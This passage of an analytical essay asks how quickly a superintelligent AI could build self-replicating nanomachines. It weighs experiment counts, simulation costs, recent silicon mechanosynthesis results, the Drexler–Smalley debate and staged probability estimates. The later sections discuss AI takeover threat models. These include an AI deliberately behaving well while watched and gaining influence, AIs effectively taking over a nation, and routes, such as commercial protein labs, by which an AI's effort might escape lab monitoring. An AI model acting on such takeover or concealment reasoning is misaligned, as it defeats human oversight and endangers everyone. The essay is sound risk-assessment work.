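The new phrase is vaguer, because ordinary bacteria are full of covalent bonds. Yudkowsky seems to mean machines held together throughout by covalent bonds, whereas a protein keeps its folded shape mostly through much weaker forces. The change makes the scenario easier to defend, since it no longer depends on one difficult material. But Drexler chose diamond for its stiffness, and another commenter pointed out that without that stiffness, parts would drift, steps would often fail, and the machine would need ways to repair and recycle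 its components. It would be much more like a living cell, with less reason to expect it to outperform one.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, rely less on any particular technology in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that people can expect to lose to a far more intelligent opponent without knowing how, just as a beginner can expect to lose to a strong chess program without predicting its moves. Even if they are right, their argument leaves open how long the AI would take and what people would notice in the meantime.

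### Learning from less evidence

Yudkowsky expects an AI to need few experiments because it could learn more from each one. His example is AlphaZero, a program that surpassed everything people knew about the board game Go after about a day of playing against itself. He also mentions a theoretical limit. One bit of information, such as the answer to a yes-or-no question, can eliminate at most half of the possibilities, weighted by how likely they are. Finding the right one of N equally likely designs therefore takes at least

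log₂ N

answers, or about 20 for a million designs. Someone who tried the designs one at a time would need about half a million trials on average.

An experimenter can get close to this limit only with experiments that each rule out about half of the remaining designs. If one design in a million works, testing a single design almost always eliminates only that design. To do better, the AI needs a theory that connects the designs, so that it can learn about thousands of others from one failure. The minimum number of experiments it needs depends mostly on how good its theory is.

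AlphaZero had a perfect theory of Go because the game's rules are complete, and a computer can apply them with little computation. titotal notes that a program can play a hundred thousand games of Go a minute, while experimenters have to order parts, prepare samples and maintain equipment. Yudkowsky partly agrees, saying in *AGI Ruin* that a million failed attempts to build nanotechnology would be too expensive, so an AI would have to apply what it had learned from cheaper problems.

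Yudkowsky's best example of such learning is protein folding. Critics used to ask how even a superintelligence could predict a protein's folded shape, and in 2020 the program AlphaFold 2 did this well for most natural proteins. Yudkowsky has since pointed out that his scenario needed less than that, because a designer can choose unusual proteins that fold predictably. Drexler had made the same argument in 1981. It's a good reply to anyone who thinks a problem is intractable because its general form is intractable, and it could apply to mechanosynthesis too.

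But AlphaFold, which made many later experiments unnecessary, learned from the Protein Data Bank, where experimenters had deposited well over 100,000 protein structures in about fifty years. Nobody has a comparable collection for mechanosynthesis. The attempts counted in CBN's three preprints on reactions total fewer than 800, all made with one of two closely related tools.

Protein design gives some idea of how many trials a good model can replace. In 2023 Watson and colleagues at the University of Washington used an AI program called RFdiffusion to design proteins that stick to chosen targets. About 19 percent of the designs worked, roughly a hundred times the success rate of an earlier method, so the program replaced about 99 percent of the trials needed to find a working design.

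The remaining 1 percent would still be a serious problem for a plan that has to work the first time. If a machine needed ten new proteins and each had a 19 percent chance of working, all ten would work at the first attempt about six times in 100 million. For even odds of all ten working, each would need a 93 percent chance. But if the AI could test the proteins separately and retry the ones that failed, it would need only about 53 tests on average. The scenario is therefore much more plausible if the AI can run a few dozen rounds of experiments than if it gets no feedback.

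### What accurate simulation costs

An AI might get that feedback from a computer instead of a laboratory. Physicists know the laws that govern chemical reactions about as well as Go players know the rules of Go, and nobody expects a molecular tool to reveal new laws. But applying the known laws exactly takes far too much computing.

An exact calculation has to consider every arrangement of all the electrons together. On a grid with 10 points in each of three directions, one electron has 1,000 possible positions, and N electrons have 1,000ᴺ possible arrangements. A sodium atom and a chlorine atom have 28 electrons between them, so even this coarse grid gives 10⁸⁴ arrangements, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

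Chemists therefore use approximations, whose cost typically rises as a power of the system's size:

cost ∝ Nᵖ.

For density functional theory (DFT), p is usually about 3, so doubling the number of atoms multiplies the work by 2³ = 8. CCSD(T), which chemists often use as a standard of accuracy for small molecules, has a p of 7, so doubling the atoms multiplies the work by 2⁷ = 128. If both calculations took an hour for 15 atoms, then for 240 atoms the DFT calculation would take less than six months and the CCSD(T) calculation about 30,000 years. Even with a machine a million times as fast, a chemist could use CCSD(T) on a molecule only about seven times as large in the same time.

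This makes it hopeless to simulate a whole nanomachine with CCSD(T), but a designer would rarely need to. Only a few atoms take part in each reaction, so a chemist can model those accurately and use a faster, less accurate method for the rest. CBN's researchers did something like this, using DFT for the reacting atoms and a faster method for their surroundings. Newer versions of CCSD(T) also ignore most of the weak influence that distant electrons have on each other, and the computing time they need for large molecules grows almost in proportion to the molecule's size. Seventh-power growth is a feature of one algorithm, and a very capable AI might well find better ones.

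Accuracy is harder to get than these newer versions suggest. CCSD(T) is least reliable when bonds are breaking or several electrons are unpaired, and both are common in mechanosynthesis. Designers also can't stop simulating a part's atoms until they know how the part behaves. An engineer can design a new circuit board that works the first time because other people have already measured every chip on it, but nobody has measured the parts of a nanomachine.

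### Machine-learned chemistry

Machine learning has sped up simulation more than it has improved its accuracy. In 2025 Levine and colleagues, who included researchers at Meta, released Open Molecules 2025, a collection of more than 100 million DFT calculations on systems of up to 350 atoms. The calculations took about 6 billion hours of processor time. A model trained on them can approximate the result of a new DFT calculation thousands of times faster than a computer could run the full calculation.

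That could help a lot with finding tools and spotting side reactions. A designer could screen millions of candidate molecules instead of the 24 that Freitas, Allis and Merkle compared in 2007. A simulation that used to cover 10 trillionths of a second could cover a ten-millionth of a second, which is still a tenth of the time that Drexler's fastest tools would spend at a site. But a model that imitates DFT would have the same errors as DFT, which are a few tenths of an electronvolt.

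Also in 2025, Luise and colleagues at Microsoft trained an improved formula for DFT on more accurate calculations for small molecules. They reported typical errors of about 0.04 eV in the energy needed to separate a small molecule into its atoms. An error of that size still changes a calculated reaction rate about fivefold at room temperature, but it is several times smaller than the usual error.

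A strained molecule trapped between two silicon surfaces is very different from the small molecules used for training, so it is unclear how much of this accuracy would carry over. Researchers could find out by running calculations that need far more computing power or by doing the experiment. titotal expected machine learning to speed up some of the calculations modestly, which now looks too pessimistic about speed. But titotal also claimed that experiments would still be necessary even with better theory, and that has held up so far.

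### Predictions tested on silicon

CBN's experiments allow a more direct test, because the researchers published both calculated energies and results. When their carbon-placing tool pulls away from the build site, either its germanium–carbon bond or the new silicon–carbon bond has to break. The carbon stays behind only if the germanium–carbon bond breaks.

In practice, the tool nearly always left its carbon behind, although the calculated bond energies suggest, if anything, that it would keep it. Using small stand-in molecules, Cowie and colleagues calculated that the germanium–carbon bond takes 5.200 eV to break and the silicon–carbon bond 5.139 eV, so the silicon bond looks slightly weaker.

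A gap of 0.061 eV is too small to support a prediction either way. For the same two kinds of bond, Blue and colleagues calculated 5.213 and 5.184 eV. The two estimates for the silicon bond differ by 0.045 eV, which is most of the gap. Blue and colleagues said that such a small difference made the product hard to predict. Bond energy is also only the total work needed to pull two atoms apart, while which bond breaks first depends on how the pull stretches each bond and how the atoms rearrange along the way.

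Cowie and colleagues did better by simulating the whole movement. In their simulation, the germanium bond broke, as it had in the laboratory, and the germanium atom then stayed close enough to steady the carbon pair it had released. This may be why the bond breaks more easily than its energy suggests.

But they published this simulation together with the results, as a "proposed" mechanism, so it was not a blind prediction. They also had some freedom in setting up the model, since the tool's legs can attach to the surface in several ways. Researchers who already know the answer tend to look for mistakes in a simulation that disagrees with it and to trust one that agrees. To test whether simulation can replace experiments, chemists would have to publish predictions for many new tools before anyone tried them.

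The redesigned tool for removing silicon comes closer to this. On bare silicon, the germanium tool left its pair of carbon atoms behind in about half its attempts, which was a problem when Blue and colleagues wanted to remove silicon atoms. They replaced the germanium atom with carbon, which holds the pair with a bond of 5.488 eV, about 0.3 eV stronger than the silicon–carbon bond. They reasoned that the pair would stay on the tool and bring a silicon atom with it. The new tool pulled out a silicon atom in 63 of 63 trials at 4 K and in 100 of 100 at 77 K.

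This is good, though qualified, evidence that a designer can replace many trials with a simple argument about energy. Blue and colleagues also shortened the tool's legs so that it would stand on the surface in fewer ways, so the new atom may not account for all of the improvement. They had also used nearly 200 trials to learn how the first tool went wrong. And when nothing happened, the operators tried again at a greater depth, so the perfect record means that no other reaction occurred, even though the first approach didn't always work.

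The bond energies don't fully explain the result either. Three bonds of about 2.2 to 2.6 eV each hold a silicon atom in the surface, a total of 6.5 to 7.8 eV. Breaking the silicon–carbon bond instead would take only about 5.2 eV, so the silicon atom should have stayed where it was. Blue and colleagues think it comes out because its bonds break one after another, each of them fairly weak.

The table sets these results beside CBN's earlier removal of hydrogen, for which Freitas and Merkle had proposed the tool's reactive group in 2008.

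| Question | Calculated energy gap | Prediction before the experiment? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will the tool take hydrogen from the surface? | About 2 eV in favour | Yes, but for diamond | Took exactly one atom in 27 of 28 trials |
| Will the germanium tool leave its carbon on prepared silicon? | 0.06 eV against | No blind prediction | Left it in 184 of 197 trials |
| Will a tool with carbon in place of germanium keep its carbon pair? | 0.3 eV in favour | Yes, after trials with the germanium tool | Kept it in 163 of 163 trials |

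Three reactions are a small sample, and CBN may have left out predictions that failed. Still, the results fit the idea that calculation works well when the energy gap is large and poorly when it is small. This helps Yudkowsky's case, because an AI could search a huge number of possible tools for reactions with large gaps.

The experiments also produced structures that nobody seems to have predicted. When the researchers removed silicon atoms from two neighbouring rows, the atoms beside the holes moved together and formed a new bonded pair across the trough. In one larger pattern, several such pairs formed while the microscope was scanning. Simulated images later matched these structures. A planner with no laboratory would have to anticipate every such event, including those it had no reason to simulate.

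An AI that was very good at chemistry could probably skip most of the trials people would need for each reaction. But getting a long building sequence right with no trials looks very unlikely, because a single unforeseen rearrangement of atoms could spoil every later step.

### Which delays an AI could remove

Freitas and Merkle published their toolset in 2008, and CBN reported its first reactions in December 2025. The 17-year gap roughly measures how hard it was to get from designs to a few working reactions. It may have been easier than the gap suggests, because CBN kept its work quiet and could have succeeded long before it published. CBN had already been pursuing a version of diamond mechanosynthesis on silicon when titotal, in 2023, found hardly any mention of diamond mechanosynthesis after 2013 and judged the research "fairly dead".

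Better judgment could have prevented some of the delay. Moriarty told titotal that his group spent ten months on diamond and got only a few poorly resolved images. Whenever the microscope's tip became blunt, someone had to move it to a metal sample, restore it there and move it back. On silicon, a voltage pulse or a gentle push into the surface is usually enough to restore it. titotal suggested that the theorists might have produced something more useful if they had also studied silicon. An AI that had read everything about both surfaces might have started with silicon, and it might have thought of turning the microscope upside down years earlier.

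It could not think its way past the physical work. Chemists had to make the tool molecules, engineers had to build custom microscopes, and operators had to run each reaction in a cold vacuum. The paper by Blue and colleagues has 58 authors. If a fraction f of the 17 years went on thinking that an AI could do almost instantly, the project would still take

(1 − f) × 17 years.

Subtracting the time spent thinking from the 17 years leaves 8.5 years if thinking took half the time, 20 months if it took 90 percent, and two months if it took 99 percent. Nobody outside CBN can estimate this fraction well, but 99 percent seems far too high for a project with this much laboratory work. Those 17 years also produced only four reliable reactions, and a nanofactory would need many more.

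Running more laboratories at once would save further time. Suppose each of Freitas and Merkle's 65 reaction sequences needed ten rounds of experiments, and each round took a week. One laboratory would need 12.5 years, while twenty could finish in under eight months if none had to wait for another's results. In practice they would often have to wait, because each generation of tools depends on the one before.

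Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, argued in a reply to titotal's essay that a million superintelligences might solve the problem within a few years. He reasoned that we don't know, even to within several powers of ten, how much more experiment and computing the problem needs, and that such AIs could supply several powers of ten more than people have so far. For example, if the required number of experiments is equally likely to fall within any of the next ten powers of ten, a thousandfold increase has a 30 percent chance of being enough.

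titotal doubted that a million superintelligences would cooperate with each other, and thought experiments would be the bottleneck. An AI working in secret would face a dilemma. If it relied on human laboratories, it would have to work at human speed, and if it wanted an automated laboratory, people would have to spend years building one. Kokotajlo replied that the AIs need not work in secret. He imagined an obedient nation of people who simply carried out their instructions, and thought an automated laboratory might take less than a year to build, or a couple of years at most.

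Kokotajlo's answer seems right if we accept his assumption that a nation obeys the AIs. But then the AIs would have more or less taken over a country before they had any nanomachines, and titotal asked why they would still need them.

### A disputed enzyme discovery

AI systems already contribute to chemical discovery, but it can be hard to tell how much. In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic said its model Claude had helped discover a novel enzyme system, as Reuters reported in *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system* (2026). A research group in Copenhagen objected that it had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude, according to The New York Times in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026).

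If the Copenhagen group is right, Claude started with the results of years of laboratory work. It might still have noticed something in those results that people had missed, which would support Yudkowsky's view that existing data contain more than people have found. Judging that would require knowing what the group had already concluded and how much of it Claude had seen. Either way, this would be poor evidence that an AI can do without the laboratory work.

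Finding an enzyme system is also a different task from building a nanomachine, because the enzymes already worked and someone had to recognise what they did. An AI designing a nanomachine has no working example to study unless it stays close to biology.

### Catastrophe without nanomachines

Many people who doubt the nanomachine scenario still think AI could cause a catastrophe. *AGI Ruin* itself lists other dangers, such as an AI that manipulates people or builds a more intelligent successor on computers it has hacked. Kokotajlo thought that if superintelligences needed ten years or more to develop nanotechnology, they would probably find better ways to take over the world. Proving assemblers impossible would therefore not show that AI is safe.

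The amount of experimentation needed mainly affects how long an AI would depend on people. An AI needs electricity, replacement chips and someone to repair its equipment. If it killed everyone before it could replace their labor, it would soon stop running. Self-replicating nanomachines would let it do without human workers very quickly. But if building them took years of laboratory work, the AI would have to keep people alive and reasonably cooperative during that time, and some of them might notice unusual orders or experiments.

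How much experimentation an AI would need bears on one of Yudkowsky's central claims, that developers must make an AI safe on the "first critical try" because an unsafe one would kill everyone before they could correct the mistake. If the AI needed human laboratories for years, developers might get several chances to find and fix a fault. But the extra time helps only if they can tell that something is wrong. Yudkowsky expects a sufficiently capable AI to deliberately behave well while it is being watched, and it could spend those years gaining money, influence and access to laboratories.

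Even without nanotechnology, an AI could stop depending on people. If companies build automated factories and general-purpose robots for commercial reasons, an AI that controlled enough of them could maintain its own power supply, make its own chips, and run whatever experiments it needed.

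## How to judge a technology nobody has built

How long an AI would need to build nanomachines matters only if the machines are possible, and informed people still disagree about that. Philosophers and historians have tried to explain why Drexler and Smalley could not settle the question, and their explanations suggest some better ways to answer it.

### Did Drexler and Smalley share any standards?

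The philosopher Otávio Bueno, in *The Drexler-Smalley Debate on Nanotechnology* (2004), used the published exchange to argue that the two positions were incommensurable, meaning they shared no standard for deciding who was right. Drexler relied on mechanical theories and Smalley on chemical ones. Drexler used "assembler" to mean an engineer's prototype on paper, while Smalley used it to mean a chemical system that someone has to control. They also disagreed about method, since Drexler thought a design that broke no known law was enough to show possibility, while Smalley wanted laboratory results. Bueno concluded that each could fault the other only by assuming his own standards.

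The texts support Bueno on method, but much less on theory. He wrote that Drexler never answered Smalley's challenge about chemistry without water. But in his reply Drexler cited transition-state theory, a standard chemical theory of reaction rates, and suggested how a rigid machine could do the work of a solvent. Bueno conceded in a footnote that Drexler would presumably accept that chemical theories were relevant. Smalley agreed that enzymes can do precise chemistry. Bensaude-Vincent (2004), in *Two Cultures of Nanotechnology?*, pointed out that Drexler and his opponents both took inspiration from living systems and described them as machines. By the end, Drexler and Smalley mostly disagreed about the factual question of how many reactions would work.

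Bueno thought that instruments could help resolve the dispute, because Drexler and Smalley agreed that nobody could build an assembler without suitable microscopes. He inferred that Smalley was justified in demanding detectable results before anyone called assemblers possible. That doesn't follow, because Drexler could agree that building an assembler requires a microscope and still deny that showing it is possible requires one, just as Tsiolkovsky didn't need a rocket to show that spaceflight was possible.

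Bueno's practical advice was better than his argument for it. CBN's experiments on silicon are evidence by both Drexler's and Smalley's standards. They count against Smalley's claims about fingers and water, but they have not yet overturned his short list of reliable reactions. If the two positions had really been incommensurable, it is hard to see how we could have learned so much about both from one set of experiments.

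### Money and reputation

Sociologists and historians have paid more attention to who gained from the dispute. In *Bounding an emerging technology*, Kaplan and Radin (2011) treated it as "boundary work", the effort to decide what belongs to a field and who may speak for it. They examined existing accounts of the debate and how the debaters and the press shaped it. They argued that magazines close to science, which they called "para-scientific" media, had recruited Drexler and Smalley to reduce complicated uncertainties to two extreme views. In a talk on the same research, Kaplan stressed the role of editorial decisions.

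The Chemical & Engineering News feature fits this account fairly well. Baum explained in the introduction that the magazine's news editor coordinated the four letters as a "Point-Counterpoint". The format had no place for someone like Moriarty, who thought a few mechanosynthetic steps were possible but a factory was a remote prospect.

But the quarrel began before the magazine feature. Smalley had called the machines "simply not possible" in 2001, and Drexler had already accused him of misrepresentation. Three months before the feature, Salon's *Nano Inc. vs. Nano Think* (2003) said nanotechnology was "real enough for government money" and invited the squabbling to begin. Editors probably made the two sides look further apart and more evenly matched than they were, but the extreme positions came from the two men themselves.

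*The Visioneers* (2013), by the historian Patrick McCray, draws on archives and interviews to follow Drexler from his student work with Gerard O'Neill, a Princeton physicist who designed space colonies in the 1970s. McCray coined "visioneer" for people who imagine a very different future, do real engineering towards it and campaign for public support. In his account, Drexler's campaign helped make nanotechnology exciting, but the field's new leaders sidelined him once large sums of government money arrived.

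This explains some things that Bueno's account does not. Smalley said that *Engines of Creation* had started his own interest in the subject, so he could hardly have found Drexler's ideas unintelligible. Politicians also went on using Drexler's language. Michael Burgess, a Texas congressman quoted in The New Atlantis, told the House in November 2003 that the country was moving "from an age of miniaturization to an age of self-replication". The NanoBusiness Alliance had lobbied to drop the study of molecular manufacturing from the bill Burgess was discussing, and its head dismissed the ideas of Drexler and his supporters as "comic relief". Granqvist and Laurila (2011), in *Rage against Self-replicating Machines*, noted how little researchers understood about the role of popular movements in the birth of scientific fields. In this case, the movement seems to have helped raise money for a field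 whose members then disowned it.

Drexler's allies at the Foresight Institute claimed that Smalley attacked assemblers because he feared for government funding after the computer scientist Bill Joy warned about nanotechnology in *Wired* in April 2000. Smalley did have interests at stake, since he was a leading advocate of the government's nanotechnology programme and had founded a company to sell carbon nanotubes. But Drexler's reputation and the institute's purpose depended on assemblers being possible, so one could accuse them of self-interest too.

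Motives should affect how much we trust a bare assertion. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an expert with no stake would call assemblers impossible 90 percent of the time if they were impossible and 10 percent of the time if they were possible. Someone who started at even odds should become 90 percent confident that assemblers are impossible after hearing this expert say so. If an expert with funding to protect would also say so 90 percent of the time if they were impossible, but 60 percent of the time if they were possible, that person's confidence should rise only to 60 percent. We don't need to make this adjustment for an argument we can check ourselves. For example, the ribosome refutes the general version of the fat fingers objection, regardless of what Drexler hoped to gain by mentioning it.

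### From "if" to "then"

The philosopher Alfred Nordmann (2007), in *If and Then*, objected to the practice of debating the consequences of machines like Drexler's. He wrote that such debates begin with a possibility and end with a demand. In one of his examples, if molecular manufacturing were achievable within 20 to 50 years, we would need to prepare now for global abundance and a new kind of economy. The first half of that sentence is a guess, but readers are asked to act as though it were settled. Nordmann called this "foreshortening the conditional".

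He objected that it makes remote possibilities look like forecasts and uses up scarce ethical attention on futures that may never come. He also thought it makes technology seem to arrive by itself, when people choose what to fund and build. *Small, but Determined* (Mody 2004) had traced the unusual forms of this technological determinism in nanotechnology to the field's roots in futurism.

Nordmann objected to only some claims that begin with "if". He contrasted his examples with the warning that the Netherlands will be under water within decades if global warming continues on its current trend. That warning led people to ask whether the trend would continue and whether they could stop it, which are both questions about the present. People discussing molecular manufacturing tended to skip the equivalent questions, such as which reactions work and what anyone would have to build next.

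Nordmann also complained that enthusiasts confuse what is physically possible (whatever the laws of nature do not forbid) with what is technically possible (what people can build). Soft Machines' *Against nanoethics* reports that he wanted scientists with the courage to separate the two in public, and that he repeated the physicist Jürgen Altmann's call for an academy to report on whether molecular manufacturing was a real possibility. So he wanted people to examine whether the technology was possible before they argued about its consequences.

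The usual reply is that waiting for proof may leave no time to prepare. If a defence takes ten years to build and the proof comes two years before the danger, those who waited will be unprotected for eight years. By Drexler's figures, a nanofactory could copy itself in under three hours, so waiting to see a working one would leave very little time to prepare. A small chance of an enormous disaster can also deserve more attention than a near-certain but minor harm.

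This seems right about waiting for a finished machine, but earlier signs should appear. Before anyone has a factory, someone will probably have to build a second layer of atoms, recharge a used tool, and make a new tool with an old one. Governments could prepare in stages, spending a little now to test the chemistry and more if those steps succeed. That would take account of Nordmann's point that attention is scarce, and it resembles Jones's advice to fund preliminary studies first.

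On its own, the reply would also justify putting any invented disaster ahead of every real problem, as long as the disaster was large enough. To avoid this, someone has to estimate how likely the danger is, even if only roughly.

### A worked estimate

Suppose a highly capable AI tried to build a self-replicating nanofactory. The chance that it would succeed within, say, five years is the product of three others:

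P(success) = P(possible) × P(route | possible) × P(short | route).

The first is the chance that physics permits the machine. The second is the chance that, if physics permits it, some sequence of buildable steps leads from today's tools to the machine. The third is the chance that, if such a sequence exists, the AI could complete it in five years.

Two people published probabilities for the first stage in September 2023, in the comments under *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots*. titotal put the chance that a self-copying, general-purpose diamondoid nanofactory is possible at 0 to 10 percent, and Kokotajlo put it at about 80 percent. With any material allowed, titotal gave more than 95 percent to something self-replicating and "more impressive than bacteria and viruses", and Kokotajlo gave 95 percent to something dramatically more impressive and programmable than ordinary life. These last two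 estimates are for different things, since a much-improved bacterium might satisfy only titotal's description. titotal also professed to have no idea how impressive such machines could get.

The table's numbers for physical possibility come from titotal and Kokotajlo, and 5 percent is the midpoint of titotal's range. The other numbers are illustrative.

| Machine | Possible | Route, if possible | Short, if there is a route | All three |
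|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamondoid, titotal | 5% | 90% | 10% | 0.45% |
| Diamondoid, Kokotajlo | 80% | 90% | 10% | 7.2% |
| Any material | 95% | 90% | 10% | 8.6% |
| Any material, faster AI | 95% | 90% | 50% | 43% |

For diamondoid, the disagreement about physics changes the answer 16-fold. If any material will do, raising the probability that physics allows the technology from 95 percent to certainty would raise the answer only from 8.6 to 9 percent. Nearly all the remaining doubt is about the route to building it, especially how much laboratory work it would take.

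Kokotajlo's other guesses show the same pattern. He put the chance that some very powerful nanofactory would arrive at about 50 percent, and the chance of a diamondoid one at about 5 percent. Dividing by his figures for physical possibility gives 53 percent and 6 percent for all the later stages combined. So he thought a diamondoid factory was probably possible, but expected something easier to serve the same purpose first. He also admitted that he had made up the 50 percent, and suspected that titotal's numbers were made up too.

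New evidence should change these estimates. titotal gave a low figure partly because of the problem of tools sticking to each other, and wrote that depositing even one carbon pair had "turned out to be too hard". CBN has since deposited carbon pairs on silicon in more than 90 percent of attempts, using tools spaced apart on a surface. Suppose, again for illustration, that this result was three times as likely if diamondoid factories are possible as if they are not. Then titotal's 5 percent becomes about 14 percent and Kokotajlo's 80 percent becomes about 92 percent. With the other stages unchanged, the final answers become 1.2 percent and 8.3 percent. The gap is smaller than before, but still about sevenfold.

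### Too many stages, or too few

Yudkowsky has warned against estimates of this kind, calling the error the multiple-stage fallacy. Someone who splits an event into enough stages and gives each a modest probability can make almost anything look unlikely. His example was the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 gave Donald Trump about a 2 percent chance of winning the Republican nomination, which Trump went on to win. Silver had listed six stages Trump would have to get through and given each about a 50 percent chance.

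The arithmetic usually goes wrong because the stages depend on each other. Suppose a machine needs ten reactions, and the chemistry is either favorable, so that each has a 98 percent chance of working, or unfavorable, so that each has a 10 percent chance. If both cases are equally likely, any one reaction has a 54 percent chance of working. Multiplying ten of those chances together gives 0.2 percent. The right answer is about 41 percent, because there is a 50 percent chance that the chemistry is favorable, and then all ten reactions will probably work. People who multiply stages often forget that success at the early ones makes success at the later ones more likely.

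They also leave out alternatives. titotal reasoned that one unworkable step would ruin the diamondoid process. That is true of a fixed process, but a designer can look for a way around the step. If there were four independent routes, each with a 10 percent chance of working, there would be a 34 percent chance that at least one worked.

The opposite mistake is to tell a detailed story and not notice how many things it requires. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group about a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by the same break. The second group's estimate was about three times as high. The invasion made a better story, but requiring an invasion as well could only lower the probability.

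Yudkowsky's scenario in *AGI Ruin* has this problem, because every step from the designed proteins to the simultaneous attack has to work. He offered the scenario only as a lower bound, so the failure of one detail would not refute his broader claim that an AI could find some way to win. But then the details can't make the broader claim more convincing either. Replacing "diamondoid" with "covalently bonded", as he later did, didn't refute the broader claim, but losing its best-known example should have made it at least a little less credible.

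Numerical estimates are still worth making despite these two mistakes. With only three stages, an estimator can think carefully about how they depend on each other, then compare the product of their probabilities with a direct guess at the overall probability. If the two are far apart, as 8.6 percent is from Kokotajlo's 50 percent, the estimator should find out which stage explains the gap. In this case, it is almost certainly the third stage.

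### Unknown laws and unexplored consequences

A technology can surprise its evaluators by using an undiscovered law of nature or by using known laws in a way nobody has worked out. The dispute over assemblers concerns the second kind of surprise. Drexler, Smalley, Jones and Moriarty all accepted the same quantum mechanics, and titotal expected that any solution to the sticky fingers problem would almost certainly use kinds of bond that chemists already know.

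When the laws are known, evaluators can set some limits on machines that nobody has designed yet. Burning a kilogram of carbon releases about 33 megajoules, so any machine that turns carbon dioxide back into solid carbon has to supply at least that much energy. A solid carbon cube one micrometre wide weighs about 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁵ kg. In full sunlight, which delivers about 1,000 watts per square metre, one face of it catches at most 10⁻⁹ watts. If it lived on air and sunlight, it could not copy itself in less than

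(3.5 × 10⁻¹⁵ kg × 3.3 × 10⁷ J/kg) / 10⁻⁹ W ≈ 115 seconds.

A flake a tenth as thick could do it in 12 seconds. The supply of material sets another limit, because a cubic metre of air contains only about 0.2 grams of carbon, and each kilogram of machines would need all the carbon from about 5,000 cubic metres. No AI, however clever, could design a machine that beats these limits. But the limits are not very reassuring, since a replicator that took a hundred times as long as the cube's minimum would still be alarming. They also don't show whether a workable design exists.

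Limits based on a familiar mechanism are much less reliable than limits based on the conservation of energy or matter. For years many physicists thought that no material would superconduct (carry current without resistance) much above 30 K. In 1986 Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller found a ceramic that did so at about 35 K, and within a year others had found one that worked above 90 K. Nobody had to revise quantum mechanics, but theorists still disagree about why these ceramics superconduct. Smalley's claim about fingers was also a limit of the less reliable kind, because it assumed one particular way of controlling atoms.

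An undiscovered law can invalidate even a careful energy calculation. In 1862 the physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, used the energy sources he knew of to calculate that the Sun had almost certainly not lit the Earth for 500 million years. The Sun is in fact about 4.6 billion years old, and nuclear fusion has kept it shining that long. Thomson had added that his conclusion would fail if there were sources of energy "now unknown to us". Any new effect must be consistent with every experiment done so far, so it is probably weak, rare or confined to conditions that nobody has tried. That narrows the possibilities, but an evaluator still has no list of effects to test for.

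Evaluators can also watch laboratories. titotal thought people would have a good chance of detecting an AI's attempt to build nanomachines if they looked. CBN's method of mechanosynthesis needs custom microscopes, liquid helium and a large team, all of which leave traces in purchases, patents and hiring. But titotal missed those traces, and they are specific to one known route. A route through commercial protein laboratories would look much more like ordinary business.

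Watching for new experiments might not catch an AI that discovers an unknown law. The AI would need data, because nobody can deduce such a law from the known ones, but the data may already exist. Astronomers had known since 1859 that Mercury's orbit did not quite fit Newton's theory, and in 1915 Einstein explained the discrepancy with a new theory of gravity, without needing any new observations. An evaluator who watched only for new experiments would have missed his discovery, though probably not an attempt to build something with it.
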